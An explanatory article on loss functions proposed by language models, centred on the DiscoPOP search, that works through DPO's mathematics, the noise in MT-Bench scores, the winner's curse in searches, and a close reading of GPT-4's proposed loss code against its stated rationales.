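# Readable code and stated rationales of training objectives proposed by language models

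## What a language model hands over when it proposes a training objective

A training objective, or loss function, is a formula that turns a model's performance on a piece of training data into a single number, where lower is better. Training changes the model's internal settings in small steps to lower that number, so the formula determines what the model learns. People have mostly written these formulas by hand, but language models now write them too. A language model proposes a new loss as a few lines of code, with a sentence or two on why it should work. A computer trains another model with that loss, tests the result and sends back a score, and the proposing model tries again.

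The best-documented case is the search that produced the DiscoPOP loss. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) publishes the prompt used in the search, the code of seven successful losses and the log of a whole run. Later work has taken the practice further. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 64 algorithms for training language models to solve mathematics problems, 63 of them machine-made variants of the original. *RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model edits the code of learning algorithms, and short written "insights" drawn from the winning algorithms are added to its next prompt.

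So whoever has to approve a machine-made training method gets a score, some code and a reason. Some earlier automated searches offered much less, because they stored the objective as a neural network that nobody could read. It is less clear whether the reason explains why the loss works. Sakana AI, where part of the DiscoPOP team worked, wrote in its post about the project that the model's stated thoughts show "an intelligent thought and composition process". Checking that judgement takes some knowledge of the losses and of how the search produced them.

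### From a pair of answers to a loss

DiscoPOP is a loss for preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers compared by a judge, so nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. Each record holds a prompt, the answer the judge preferred (the chosen answer) and the other answer (the rejected answer). The judge may be a person, though Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most popular datasets of this kind now rely on a strong model's ratings.

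The older way to use such pairs has two stages. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people like, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from the reference model, a frozen copy of it from the start of the second stage. The constant β sets the strength of that penalty.

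Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that some algebra makes the separate reward model unnecessary. They start from a standard assumption about raters, the Bradley–Terry model: the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. That difference goes through the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-x)), which turns any number into a probability. Next, for any given reward, they write down the language model that best trades reward against drift. Its probability for an answer equals the reference model's probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives

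reward = β × log(trained model's probability / reference model's probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term is very expensive to compute. But both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a quantity made of four log-probabilities, the log-ratio difference ρ:

ρ = [log π(chosen) - log π(rejected)] - [log π_ref(chosen) - log π_ref(rejected)]

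Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a whole answer, and π_ref is the reference model's probability for it. The loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) is then

log(1 + exp(-βρ)).

The second bracket corrects for how likely an answer already was before training. Without it, a loss could reward the model for preferences it had from the start, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

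Suppose, for example, that the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of -42 and the rejected answer -40, so the rejected answer is more likely. The trained model starts out identical to the reference model, so both brackets equal -2, ρ is 0, and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. Some steps later, the trained model gives the chosen answer -38 and the rejected one -46. Its bracket is now 8, while the reference bracket is still -2, so ρ is 10. With β at 0.05, βρ is 0.5 and the loss has fallen to 0.474. If training had instead moved ρ to -10, the loss would be 0.974.

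The strength of the push on each pair also changes, in proportion to σ(-βρ). This factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 at ρ = 10 and 0.62 at ρ = -10, so pairs that the model gets wrong count for more. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model's output degenerate.

β in this formula is a multiplier on ρ. Raise it from 0.05 to 0.5, and the same ρ of 10 gives a loss of 0.007, which leaves training almost nothing to do on that pair. A large β thus lets a small departure from the reference model satisfy the loss, which is how the multiplier does the job of the old drift penalty.

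Now suppose the trained model had instead arrived at -45 for the chosen answer and -53 for the rejected one. The bracket is still 8, ρ is still 10, and the loss is still 0.474, although the chosen answer has become *less* likely than it was under the reference model. Lambert writes that in practice the probabilities of both answers often fall, the rejected one further. The usual summary of DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues also give, is that it raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of the others. That summary misses something the formula allows, even though DPO is a one-line loss that human experts wrote with a full derivation.

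The search for DiscoPOP looks for a better function to replace log(1 + exp(-x)) in DPO's loss, where x is βρ. Any function that turns the four log-probabilities into a number is a candidate. One well-known alternative is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 - x). With β = 0.05 and ρ = 10, its value is 0.5, close to DPO's 0.474, but its gradient with respect to ρ is constant until ρ reaches 20 and zero after that, while DPO's shrinks as ρ grows but never reaches zero. The gain from a better function may be modest, since Lambert thinks the choice among algorithms of this family matters far less than the initial model and the data.

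### One turn of the search

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, proposed the losses in the DiscoPOP search. Sakana AI says that Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 could generally write suitable losses too, and that the team chose GPT-4 to see what a frontier model could do.

GPT-4 first received instructions to act as a machine learning researcher testing loss functions and to reply with three fields: "thought", for its thinking in designing the next function; "name"; and "code", for the exact Python function to run. A sample reply showed DPO in this format. The instructions explained the four log-probabilities the function receives, stated that β equals 0.05, and allowed extra constants inside the function. They described GPT-4 as deeply familiar with the literature on classification losses, gave it the goal of maximizing performance, and told it to "be creative and reference prior literature when possible."

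A second message listed four losses by human researchers, each with its code and its score, called fitness. DPO scored 7.8875, the hinge loss scored 7.88125, and the other two scored lower. GPT-4 then sent its first proposal, and each turn after that went as follows.

1. A program extracts the code and runs unit tests, which are quick checks that the function works at all. If it fails, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again. In the published run, one proposal returned a single average where the program expected one loss value per pair, and the next reply repaired it.
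2. The new loss takes DPO's place in an existing training recipe. The model in training is a version of Google's Gemma with 7 billion parameters, already tuned on sample conversations. It trains for two passes over a set of preference pairs. All other settings stay the same, including β, so that only the loss differs between candidates. One run takes about half an hour on eight Nvidia A100 chips.
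3. The trained model answers the questions of a test named MT-Bench, and a judge model grades the answers.
4. GPT-4 receives the average grade and a request for the next proposal. Its own earlier proposals and their scores remain in view.

Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 candidates in this way, or some fifty hours of training at that rate.

Everything in the search depends on the MT-Bench score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark, which has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 also grades the answers. Zheng and colleagues' published judge prompt sets a scale from 1 to 10, although Lu and colleagues describe the scale as starting at 0. GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people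 matched each other. But it graded mathematics poorly, accepting a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials on ten problems with the standard prompt. Zheng and colleagues also warn that grading answers one at a time may miss subtle differences between models.

The losses in this search differed only slightly in score. Eighty questions with two turns each make 160 grades, so one extra point on a single answer raises the average by 0.00625. That is the entire gap between DPO and the hinge loss in GPT-4's starting list. The best loss the search found beat DPO by only 0.09.

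In a typical exchange early in the published run, GPT-4 proposed adding an "adaptive margin" to DPO, so that the model would have to favour the chosen answer by an amount that varied from pair to pair. In the "thought" field it wrote that this could penalize confident mistakes more heavily. The objective scored 7.519, well below DPO. In its next "thought", GPT-4 wrote that the margin had brought no improvement and might have introduced too much variability, then argued for a different idea, a sum of the DPO and hinge losses.

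Two features of this setup limit how far the "thought" field can be trusted. First, the loop tests only the code. A loss with a mistaken rationale scores as high as one with the same code and a correct rationale, so the loop doesn't filter out bad explanations. Second, the instructions asked for references to the literature, so when GPT-4 writes that a known technique inspired a proposal, the reference is weak evidence about where the idea came from.

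### Four kinds of explanation

Readers encounter a loss like DiscoPOP with explanations from several sources, which are easy to confuse because they sound alike.

The **rationale** is the reason the proposing model gives for a candidate before anyone has tested it, so the model could not have tailored that reason to the score. The rationale amounts to a prediction, and Sakana AI describes the model's output as a hypothesis, a name and an implementation.

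The model also provides **names and comments in the code**. GPT-4 named the loss later called DiscoPOP "log ratio modulated loss" and commented beside one line, "Modulate the mixing coefficient based on the log ratio magnitudes". These were also written before the test, but they describe what the code does, so a reader can check them by reading the code alone. Comments and variable names don't affect how a program runs, so it can run perfectly even if they are misleading.

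The model writes its **reading of a score** after the test. When GPT-4 wrote that the adaptive margin might have introduced too much variability, it was explaining a known failure from a single number. Many other faults could have produced the same number.

Last, there is the **human researchers' analysis**. Lu and colleagues studied the shape of the DiscoPOP loss and suggested, without input from GPT-4, that an odd dip in its curve might help with noisy training data. This is post-hoc analysis, an explanation worked out after the score was known. GPT-4's comment on the adaptive margin was also post-hoc, though the researchers had much more than one number to work with.

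In the DiscoPOP record, a single "thought" usually holds both the model's interpretation of the last score and its rationale for the next candidate, so the two are hard to separate. The archive that Xia and colleagues built for their 2026 search instead stores each entry's proposal, code, course of training, test results and later reflection by the model as separate items. Readers can therefore see what the model predicted before it received the results, though its later reflection may still be false.

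### Four questions to put to a proposed loss

Someone with a proposed loss in hand needs answers to four questions:

1. Is there a gain? The score may be higher only by luck.
2. Does the code do what the model described?
3. Does the gain depend on the mechanism that the model named?
4. Did the stated reason influence the search?

Finding out whether a proposed objective brings a gain takes repeated training runs and fresh tests. Comparing the code with its description takes careful reading, and perhaps putting a few numbers through the formula, as in the DPO example above. To find out whether the named mechanism produces the gain, someone has to remove or change that part of the loss and train again, an experiment known as an ablation. A rationale is *faithful* if it reflects what actually led the model to its output. GPT-4 wrote its "thought" before its "code", and a language model's earlier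 words can shape its later ones, so the thought could have influenced the code. Finding out whether it did takes an experiment, such as altering the reason and seeing whether the proposals change.

An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. A model proposes a variant of DPO with this rationale: "Some pairs carry the wrong label. Capping the loss at 2 will stop them from dominating training." The code does cap the loss at 2, but it also multiplies ρ by 0.1 instead of the 0.05 used in the rest of the search, a change missing from the rationale. Researchers train with the new loss ten times, and it beats DPO every time on several tests, so the gain is real.

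They then remove the cap, and the scores do not change. With the multiplier at 0.1, the loss reaches 2 only when ρ falls below about -18.5, and no pair in the training records went that low, so the cap never took effect. When they restore the cap and return the multiplier to 0.05, the gain disappears, which shows that it came from the larger multiplier and not the mechanism described in the rationale.

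The rationale was wrong about why the loss worked, but it may still have strongly influenced the search. Suppose the model's next dozen proposals are all caps of some kind, but the model proposes quite different ideas when the researchers delete only that sentence from the record and rerun the search. Then the sentence did influence the search. It may even have been faithful, if the possibility of wrong labels did lead the model to write the cap.

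Mixing up these answers can lead an engineer to lose the improvement. An engineer who believed the rationale would carry the cap over to the next project but routinely set the multiplier back to its usual value. Someone who had only checked the code against the description would have found the cap in place and might have made the same mistake. When scores are as close together as those in the DiscoPOP search, the engineer would first need to establish whether there was an improvement at all.

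## Establishing that there is a gain to explain

An explanation of why a loss works presupposes that models trained with it perform better than models trained with the loss it replaces. If the higher score was luck, there is no gain to explain. An explanation can still sound convincing, because almost any loss has some feature that someone could cite as the cause. An engineer who looks for the mechanism before confirming the gain may spend days trying to explain a random fluctuation.

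Four checks guard against this: training with the same loss again using different random seeds, rescoring the winning loss after the search has picked it, testing it on other tasks, and comparing it with the old method at its best. Lu and colleagues tested their losses on other tasks but report only one MT-Bench score per loss. Their tables and log still allow rough versions of the other three checks.

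### Training the same loss again

All seven discovered losses that Lu and colleagues catalogued beat DPO on MT-Bench. The table below shows those scores beside later results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answer to one from GPT-4. The last column corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Figures after ± are standard errors, and the abbreviations are short for the names GPT-4 gave the losses, such as "dynamic blended adaptive quantile loss" for DBAQL.

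| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, the team's own run | 7.888 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 12.81 ± 0.66 |
| DPO, official model | 7.810 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 14.73 ± 0.71 |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 11.41 ± 0.57 |
| AQL | 7.953 | 11.11 ± 0.96 | 13.63 ± 0.68 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 14.89 ± 0.66 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.63 ± 1.05 | 15.55 ± 0.71 |
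| CELL | 7.925 | 10.27 ± 0.93 | 12.26 ± 0.61 |
| DiscoPOP (LRML) | 7.916 | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 14.78 ± 0.67 |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.15 ± 0.83 | 10.67 ± 0.57 |

The gains on MT-Bench run from 0.012 to 0.090 points. But DPO has two rows, one for a model the team trained and one for the official model that Hugging Face published. Both models used the same loss, but their scores differ by 0.078 points, which is larger than six of the seven gains. Small differences in setup may explain part of that difference.

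The log of the published run contains a closer, unplanned comparison. GPT-4's first proposal subtracted a margin of 0.1 from ρ in DPO and changed nothing else. The code then multiplies by β, so the argument of the loss changes by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. At the start of training, the weight on each pair becomes 0.50125 instead of 0.5, and no pair's weight can ever change by more than about half a percent. Yet the score fell from DPO's 7.8875 to 7.709. Later in the run, GPT-4 made a far bigger change by dividing ρ by 2, which is equivalent to halving β. That loss scored 7.869, only 0.019 below DPO.

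PADLL offers another such comparison. It multiplies DPO's loss by 0.9, or by 0.45 when ρ is negative. GPT-4 followed it with a version that subtracts a margin of 0.2 from ρ, which shifts the argument by 0.01, and the score dropped from 7.941 to 7.613. This comparison isolates the shift less well, because the margin also raises the threshold below which the lower weight applies from ρ = 0 to ρ = 0.2. Every preference pair starts at ρ = 0, so training with the margin begins at half the weight. After that, the change in threshold matters only for preference pairs in the narrow band between 0 and 0.2.

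Lu and colleagues do not discuss these pairs as evidence about noise, so this interpretation is an inference from their log. Most likely, repeating almost the same training can move the MT-Bench score by 0.2 or 0.3, which is two to four times the largest gain in the table. It is also possible, though hard to believe, that a shift of 0.005 really did harm the model. Two pairs, chosen afterwards because their formulas look alike, cannot give an estimate of the variance.

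Measurements of MT-Bench make the noise explanation more plausible. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, a 2025 paper on preference losses, mentions that the same model often gets different scores on the same question. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *CyclicJudge* by having five models answer the benchmark ten times and five judges grade every answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B, which is about as large as the model in the DiscoPOP search, differences between repeated answers contributed a variance of 0.266 per question. The analysis could not attribute a further 1.486 to a specific source.

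Generating new answers to the 80 questions would, by itself, give the average score a standard deviation of √(0.266/80), or about 0.06. If the whole remainder were also new noise each time, the standard deviation would be √(1.752/80), or about 0.15. The true value for a single judge should lie between these two, because part of the remainder is that judge's stable opinion of particular answers or questions. Neither figure includes the effect of training the model again, and the difference between two scores has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of one score.

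Repeated training runs could settle the question. If the standard deviation from all causes is 0.1, researchers would need about 20 runs of each loss to have an 80% chance of detecting DBAQL's lead of 0.090 at the usual 5% significance level. For DiscoPOP's lead of 0.028, they would need about 200 runs of each, or some 200 hours on the team's eight chips, four times as long as the search took. Adding questions to the test would reduce the part of the noise that comes from answers and grading, and would take less computation.

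Repeated runs also have to be independent. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared training algorithms on school mathematics problems and found that a standard PyTorch component had shuffled the data identically whatever the seed. Three DPO runs with different seeds all scored 51.18%. After the fix, three runs averaged 49.08% with a standard deviation of 0.61, and two runs with a larger model scored 16.45% and 12.43%.

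### Scoring the winner again

The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, even if each score is right on average. Suppose every candidate is as good as DPO, and each score is either 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal chance. With two candidates, both scores are too low a quarter of the time, and otherwise the higher score is 0.1 too high. On average, the winner's score is therefore 0.75 × 0.1 - 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05 too high. With four candidates, it is 0.0875 too high, although the candidates are no better.

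Errors that follow a bell curve have no upper limit, so the bias keeps growing with the number of candidates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected excess as 1.03 standard deviations for the best of 4 and 1.77 for the best of 16. For 100 candidates, roughly the number in the DiscoPOP search, the expected excess is about 2.5 standard deviations.

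Many of those 100 losses were plainly worse than DPO, so this estimate assumes that only 16 were as good and none was better. With a standard deviation of 0.06, the low end of the range above, the best of the 16 would score about 7.888 + 1.77 × 0.06 = 7.994 by luck alone. The best loss in the actual search scored 7.978. DBAQL may still be better than DPO, but a search among losses with no advantage over DPO could easily have produced its score.

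How much of a winner's lead is real depends on how much the candidates truly differ. In Hu and Tang's model, if the candidates' true quality has standard deviation s and the independent errors in their scores have standard deviation e, then on average s² / (s² + e²) of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. If s is 0.05 and e is 0.1, that share is one fifth.

Hu and Tang tested this on loops in which Qwen models rewrite their own task instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. The loops started from an already competent instruction and selected rewrites using 16 questions. The reported gains on two classification tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but accuracy on 600 fresh questions changed by -2.2 and 0.0 points.

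Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 questions that had not been used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. This used about a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not reliably improve the final result. The equivalent check for a training objective needs new questions as well as new training runs, because new seeds alone would not remove any advantage specific to the 80 questions in MT-Bench.

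### Other tasks

DBAQL, the top scorer on MT-Bench, won 10.68% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 11.23% for DPO. AQL, CELL and PFL also scored below DPO there, so four of the seven losses no longer had an advantage over it. This fits with what *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, a 2024 paper on benchmark design, found about MT-Bench. The benchmark's model rankings had a rank correlation of 89.9% with those of human voters on the Chatbot Arena site, but agreement was only 22.6% on a measure that accounts for statistical uncertainty. MT-Bench can distinguish a strong model from a weak one and still be of little use for comparing models of similar quality.

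DiscoPOP did better than DPO on AlpacaEval, with 13.21% against 11.23%. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.02² + 0.97²) ≈ 1.41 points.

The gap of 1.98 is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. This estimate assumes that the two models' errors are independent, which is only approximately true. Both models answered the same questions, so their errors are probably positively correlated, which would make the real uncertainty smaller and the gap more convincing. A question-by-question comparison of the two models would show how much smaller the uncertainty is.

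In the length-controlled results, DiscoPOP leads the team's DPO model by 1.97 points, or 2.1 standard errors. But the official DPO model scored 14.73%, just 0.05 points below DiscoPOP. The measure that favours DiscoPOP most is the length-controlled win rate against the model from which training started. On that measure, DiscoPOP reached 65.18%, the team's DPO model 63.34% and the official DPO model 59.88%. DiscoPOP's lead over the team's DPO model is more than four standard errors, but the two DPO models, which were trained with the same loss, differ by 3.46 points, nearly twice that lead. The printed standard errors reflect the choice of test questions and leave out whatever made the two DPO models different.

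Results on the remaining tasks are mixed. DPO did slightly better than DiscoPOP on three of four measures in summarizing Reddit posts. In a small experiment on writing positive film reviews, DiscoPOP earned more reward than DPO with less drift from the reference model at low values of β. The averages in that experiment are over ten sets of generated texts rather than ten training runs.

DiscoPOP had also ranked only sixth of the seven on MT-Bench. Lu and colleagues singled it out because it did consistently well on the later tasks and had an unusual shape. That is a sensible way to choose a loss, but it makes the later tasks part of the selection, so the winner's bias applies to them too. A clean test would need a task that nobody had looked at before choosing the loss.

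### A strong baseline

A new loss can beat an old one simply because the old one had poor settings. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained models with DPO at many combinations of β and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations differed by about 295 Elo points, which means the best would win an estimated 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. The overall improvement from DPO training was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below its starting point. Good settings did not carry over reliably to other model sizes or datasets.

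This matters in a search over losses because a new formula can change the effective settings without making the change obvious. Dividing ρ by 2 is the same as halving β, whatever the function is called. The DiscoPOP search tried DPO at only one setting, while GPT-4 had about 100 attempts at a new loss. The recipe was built for DPO, though, and its official model led 7-billion-parameter models on MT-Bench when it was released. A stricter comparison would use as many training runs to tune DPO as to search for new losses.

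Li's study suggests that most preference losses would do poorly in such a contest. It trained a small model with DPO and with each of 19 alternatives that human researchers had proposed, using five runs per loss. After correction for the number of comparisons, none was statistically significantly better than DPO, and one was significantly worse. The hinge loss scored 49.87% and DPO 49.76%, a gap nearly as small as the one between them in GPT-4's starting list.

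The study is too small to show that the losses are equal, though. One alternative beat DPO by 4.12 points without reaching the corrected threshold, so the study could have missed real gains of one or two points. Twelve of the 20 losses also ended training with identical loss values on all five seeds, so those repeats may not have been fully independent. The loss that did worst in this comparison did best in a separate one with a 7-billion-parameter model, so a ranking at one model size may not hold at another.

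The search method needs its own baseline. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, a 2026 study of program searches, compared elaborate evolutionary systems with simpler methods, such as asking a language model for many independent programs and keeping the best. In every setting, at least one simple method matched or beat the evolutionary system at equal budget. If independent sampling finds equally good loss functions, a chain of reasoning from one proposal to the next explains little of the success.

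### EvoRank: the same search in two spaces

*EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) rescored the winners of a language-model search on unused data, compared them with a well-tuned baseline, and got opposite results in two settings. The task was to rank hotels for searches on the travel site Expedia, using public data on 399,000 searches. The main measure, NDCG@10, rewards putting the hotels that people booked or clicked near the top of the first ten places, and equals 1 for a perfect order. Two other measures tracked bookings and revenue.

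In each round, a language model receives an earlier program with its scores and feedback, and edits the parts it may change. The system trains a ranking model made of decision trees on a small sample of searches and scores it on searches held back from that sample, which takes 5 to 40 seconds in total. The system archives the programs with the best trade-offs among the three measures, and later rounds build on them.

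Patel and Patel measured the noise of this scoring with a bootstrap. They repeatedly drew a new set of test searches at random from the existing ones, allowing duplicates, and recalculated the score each time. The spread of the results shows how much a score depends on which searches are in the test. For NDCG@10, the 95% range was ±0.007 to ±0.009. Because the method needs no new training, it takes little compute but misses variation between training runs.

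In the first campaign, the language model could edit only the code that computes the training objective's gradients. Scores rose steadily on the data used for selection, but when Patel and Patel rescored the selected programs on 60,000 searches that the loop had never used, the gains shrank to between 0.0004 and 0.0014. The best evolved objective beat its starting program by 0.0002, a difference well within chance (p = 0.76). A random search with the same budget did as well or better. The standard ranking method scored higher than all of them after 40 rounds of ordinary tuning.

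The reason was that the effects the loop had to detect were smaller than the noise in its measurements. Removing single components from the discovered objectives changed the score by 0.0005 to 0.008, mostly by less than 0.005. Giving the language model expert knowledge made the search faster but did not change the gain that survived on new data. More detailed feedback, including information about each candidate's gradients, had no measurable effect. A larger test did help. Raising the number of scoring searches from 1,600 to 6,000 halved the noise and tripled the gain that survived.

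Before the second campaign, Patel and Patel added a test they call a headroom gate. A person builds one candidate by hand from known methods, and the search goes ahead only if that candidate beats the baseline by 2.5 times the noise floor. This time the language model could edit the whole pipeline, including the input features, the choice of models and how to combine them. A hand-built candidate with new features gained 0.013 and passed the test.

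Three runs, which cost about ten dollars each, then produced similar pipelines, and all three beat the tuned baseline on the 60,000 unused searches. About 70% of the gain seen during selection remained on those searches. The best run beat the baseline by 0.0057 (95% interval 0.0041 to 0.0073) and also improved bookings, but its revenue gain was within the noise. Part of the gain is due to the prompt, which told the language model that certain kinds of features had worked.

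A check on the full dataset showed how much the baseline's tuning matters. One discovered pipeline scored 0.4490 against 0.4349 for the baseline when both kept the settings tuned on the small sample. Tuning the baseline again on the full data raised its score to 0.4544, which put it ahead. When the pipeline received comparable settings, it scored 0.4619 and led again, but by only about half the original margin.

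The failure of the first campaign is evidence about one search space and one way of scoring, and does not rule out better ranking losses. On the full dataset, however, all the objectives, including the default, scored within 0.001 of each other, which suggests there was little room for improvement on that task. The study covers a single dataset and models made of decision trees, so its results do not show whether DiscoPOP beats DPO for language models. Some loss searches may have more room for improvement. In a small image-classification study, Lu and colleagues found losses that beat the standard one, and the best three still beat it with other network designs and with twenty times as much training.

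The question of whether the available gains are larger than the noise does carry over, and it can be asked before the search begins. The three hand-built alternatives in GPT-4's starting list all scored below DPO, so none would have passed the headroom gate. GPT-4 might still have found something human researchers had missed, but there was no sign in advance that one MT-Bench score per loss would be enough to recognize it.

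## Reading the code to see what a proposed loss computes

Reading a proposed loss takes minutes and needs no training runs, so it is worth doing even while the gain is in doubt. Most of the losses in the DiscoPOP search depend on little more than ρ, and their working parts fit in about ten lines. The main difficulty is that GPT-4's names and comments suggest in advance what the reader will find. A fixed order of work keeps attention on the arithmetic:

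1. Trace every variable to the returned value. Cross out any that never get there, and note whether ρ gets there by more than one route.
2. Look for terms that hardly vary. Put in the smallest and largest values that training could produce and see how much the result changes.
3. Work out the loss and its slope at ρ = 0, where every pair starts, and at a large negative and a large positive ρ.
4. Separate the changes that reshape the loss from those that only multiply it by a constant.
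5. Change β and check whether each constant still does the same job.

Steps 2 and 3 require some idea of which values of ρ are realistic. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B Gemma* describes the official DPO model, which came from the same training recipe, and reports an average reward margin of 1.597 on pairs held back from training. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for the training software, defines this margin as β times ρ, so with β at 0.05 the average ρ was about 32. For 28% of the pairs, ρ was zero or negative. Whatever the shape of the distribution, these two figures imply a standard deviation of at least about 20, so a change of 1 in ρ is small by comparison.

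The number of pairs the function handles at once also matters. Lu and colleagues trained on eight chips with two pairs on each, and the loss function ran separately on each chip, so any average or variance in the code covers only two pairs.

### Variables that never reach the output

DBAQL, the "dynamic blended adaptive quantile loss", had the highest MT-Bench score of the search. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the data falls, so the median is the 0.5 quantile. GPT-4's code calculates a "moving quantile" from the average ρ, stores it in a variable and never uses it again. Deleting that line would leave every loss value unchanged. The code that remains computes

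c × log(1 + exp(-βρ/0.9)) + (1 - c) × exp(-0.9βρ),

where c is the sigmoid of the variance of ρ on the chip. This is a blend of DPO's loss and an exponential loss, with no quantile in it. The search's unit tests could not have caught the problem, since a program with an unused variable runs perfectly well.

Tracing variables also helps with failures. GPT-4 blamed the low score of its adaptive-margin loss on too much variability, but a few lines of algebra reveal a more specific fault. Call the trained model's bracket P and the reference model's bracket R, so that ρ = P - R. GPT-4 set the margin to |P| - |R| and subtracted it from ρ, which leaves

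(P - |P|) - (R - |R|).

When P is positive, P - |P| is zero, so the result no longer depends on the trained model. In the earlier example, with R = -2 and P = 8, the result is 4, and it stays 4 if training raises P to 20. Each pair therefore stops contributing to training as soon as the trained model gives the chosen answer the higher probability. When P is negative, P - |P| equals 2P. GPT-4's stated aim was to penalize confident mistakes more heavily. The code does this in relative terms, but only by discarding everything the model could still learn from pairs it ranks correctly. Only another training run could show whether this caused the low score.

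### Terms that hardly vary

AQL, the "adaptive quantile loss", does use its quantile. It blends DPO's loss with the hinge loss, and the weight on DPO's loss is σ(-β(ρ - m)), where m is the quantile:

m = 0.5 + 0.01 × (σ(average ρ) - 0.5).

A sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so m stays between 0.495 and 0.505. Moving it from the middle of that range to either end changes the blending weight by about 0.00006. The quantile doesn't track anything over time either, because each call to the function restarts it at 0.5. Lu and colleagues had told GPT-4 not to store its extra settings on the training object, which left it no obvious way to carry a value from one batch to the next.

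The code also contains a more basic confusion. The 0.5 in "0.5 quantile" is a share of the data, but AQL compares it with ρ as if it were a value of ρ. If ρ were spread about as widely under AQL as under DPO, the true median would probably be in the tens. In practice, AQL is a fixed blend in which the hinge loss gains weight as ρ rises.

In DBAQL, the term to check is the blending weight c. The variance of two numbers is half the square of their difference, which gives these values:

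| Difference between the two values of ρ | Variance | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.9997 |

At the first training step every ρ is 0, so the two losses have equal weight. When the two values differ by 4, the exponential loss has a weight of 0.0003. The remaining loss is DPO's with β divided by 0.9, which gives a β of about 0.056.

This conclusion assumes that DBAQL spreads ρ about as widely as DPO did in the official model. If the values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, the smallest that fits the model card, the two pairs on a chip would differ by less than 4 about one time in nine. A wider spread would make that rarer. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern with another model and loss. Only 1.35% of the training pairs in the film-review experiment had ρ between about -2.4 and 1.4.

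Near the start of training, though, DBAQL has an effect that neither its name nor its comments mention. The variance depends on ρ, so ρ affects the output through c as well as through the two losses, and both contribute to the gradient. The exponential loss is always larger than the logistic one here, so the total falls when c rises, and c rises when the two values of ρ move apart. If they are 1 and -1, the gradient through c is more than four times as strong as the gradient through the two losses, and it acts in opposite directions on the two pairs. Training therefore raises the higher ρ but also lowers the lower one, which goes against the preference in the data. When the two values differ by 4, the gradient through c falls to about 3% of the gradient through the losses.

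That early phase may matter, because training lasts only about 105 steps. Results on AlpacaEval also suggest that "DPO with a β of 0.056" is an incomplete description of DBAQL. DBAQL had a length-controlled win rate of 54.40% against the model it was trained from, nine points below the team's DPO model. That gap is more than twice the one between the two DPO models. It could come from the first steps, from the few later batches in which the two values of ρ are close, or from variation between runs. Training plain DPO several times with β at 0.056 would help separate these explanations.

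At least one "adaptive" term does adapt. AQFL, the "adaptive quantile feedback loss", calculates a threshold from the spread of ρ and gives DPO's loss more weight the further a pair lies from that threshold. The threshold is not a quantile in any usual sense, but it changes depending on which other pair happens to be on the same chip. For a pair with ρ = 40, the weight on DPO's loss is 0.98 if the other pair has ρ = 10, and 0.91 if the other pair has ρ = -10.

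### Value and slope at zero and at the extremes

The steepness of a loss determines how hard training pushes on a pair. In the table below, "push" is the steepness with respect to βρ, which for DPO equals the factor σ(-βρ). All values assume β is 0.05, and the DBAQL row assumes c has reached 1. PFL, the "policy focused loss", has two rows because its code treats two groups of pairs differently.

| Loss | Value at ρ = 0 | Push at ρ = -100 | Push at ρ = 0 | Push at ρ = 100 |
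|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| DBAQL | 0.693 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.004 |
| AQL | 0.845 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.0001 |
| PADLL | 0.624 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.006 |
| CELL | 0.847 | 75 | 0.75 | 0.007 |
| PFL, chosen answer more likely | 0.347 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| PFL, all other pairs | 2 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

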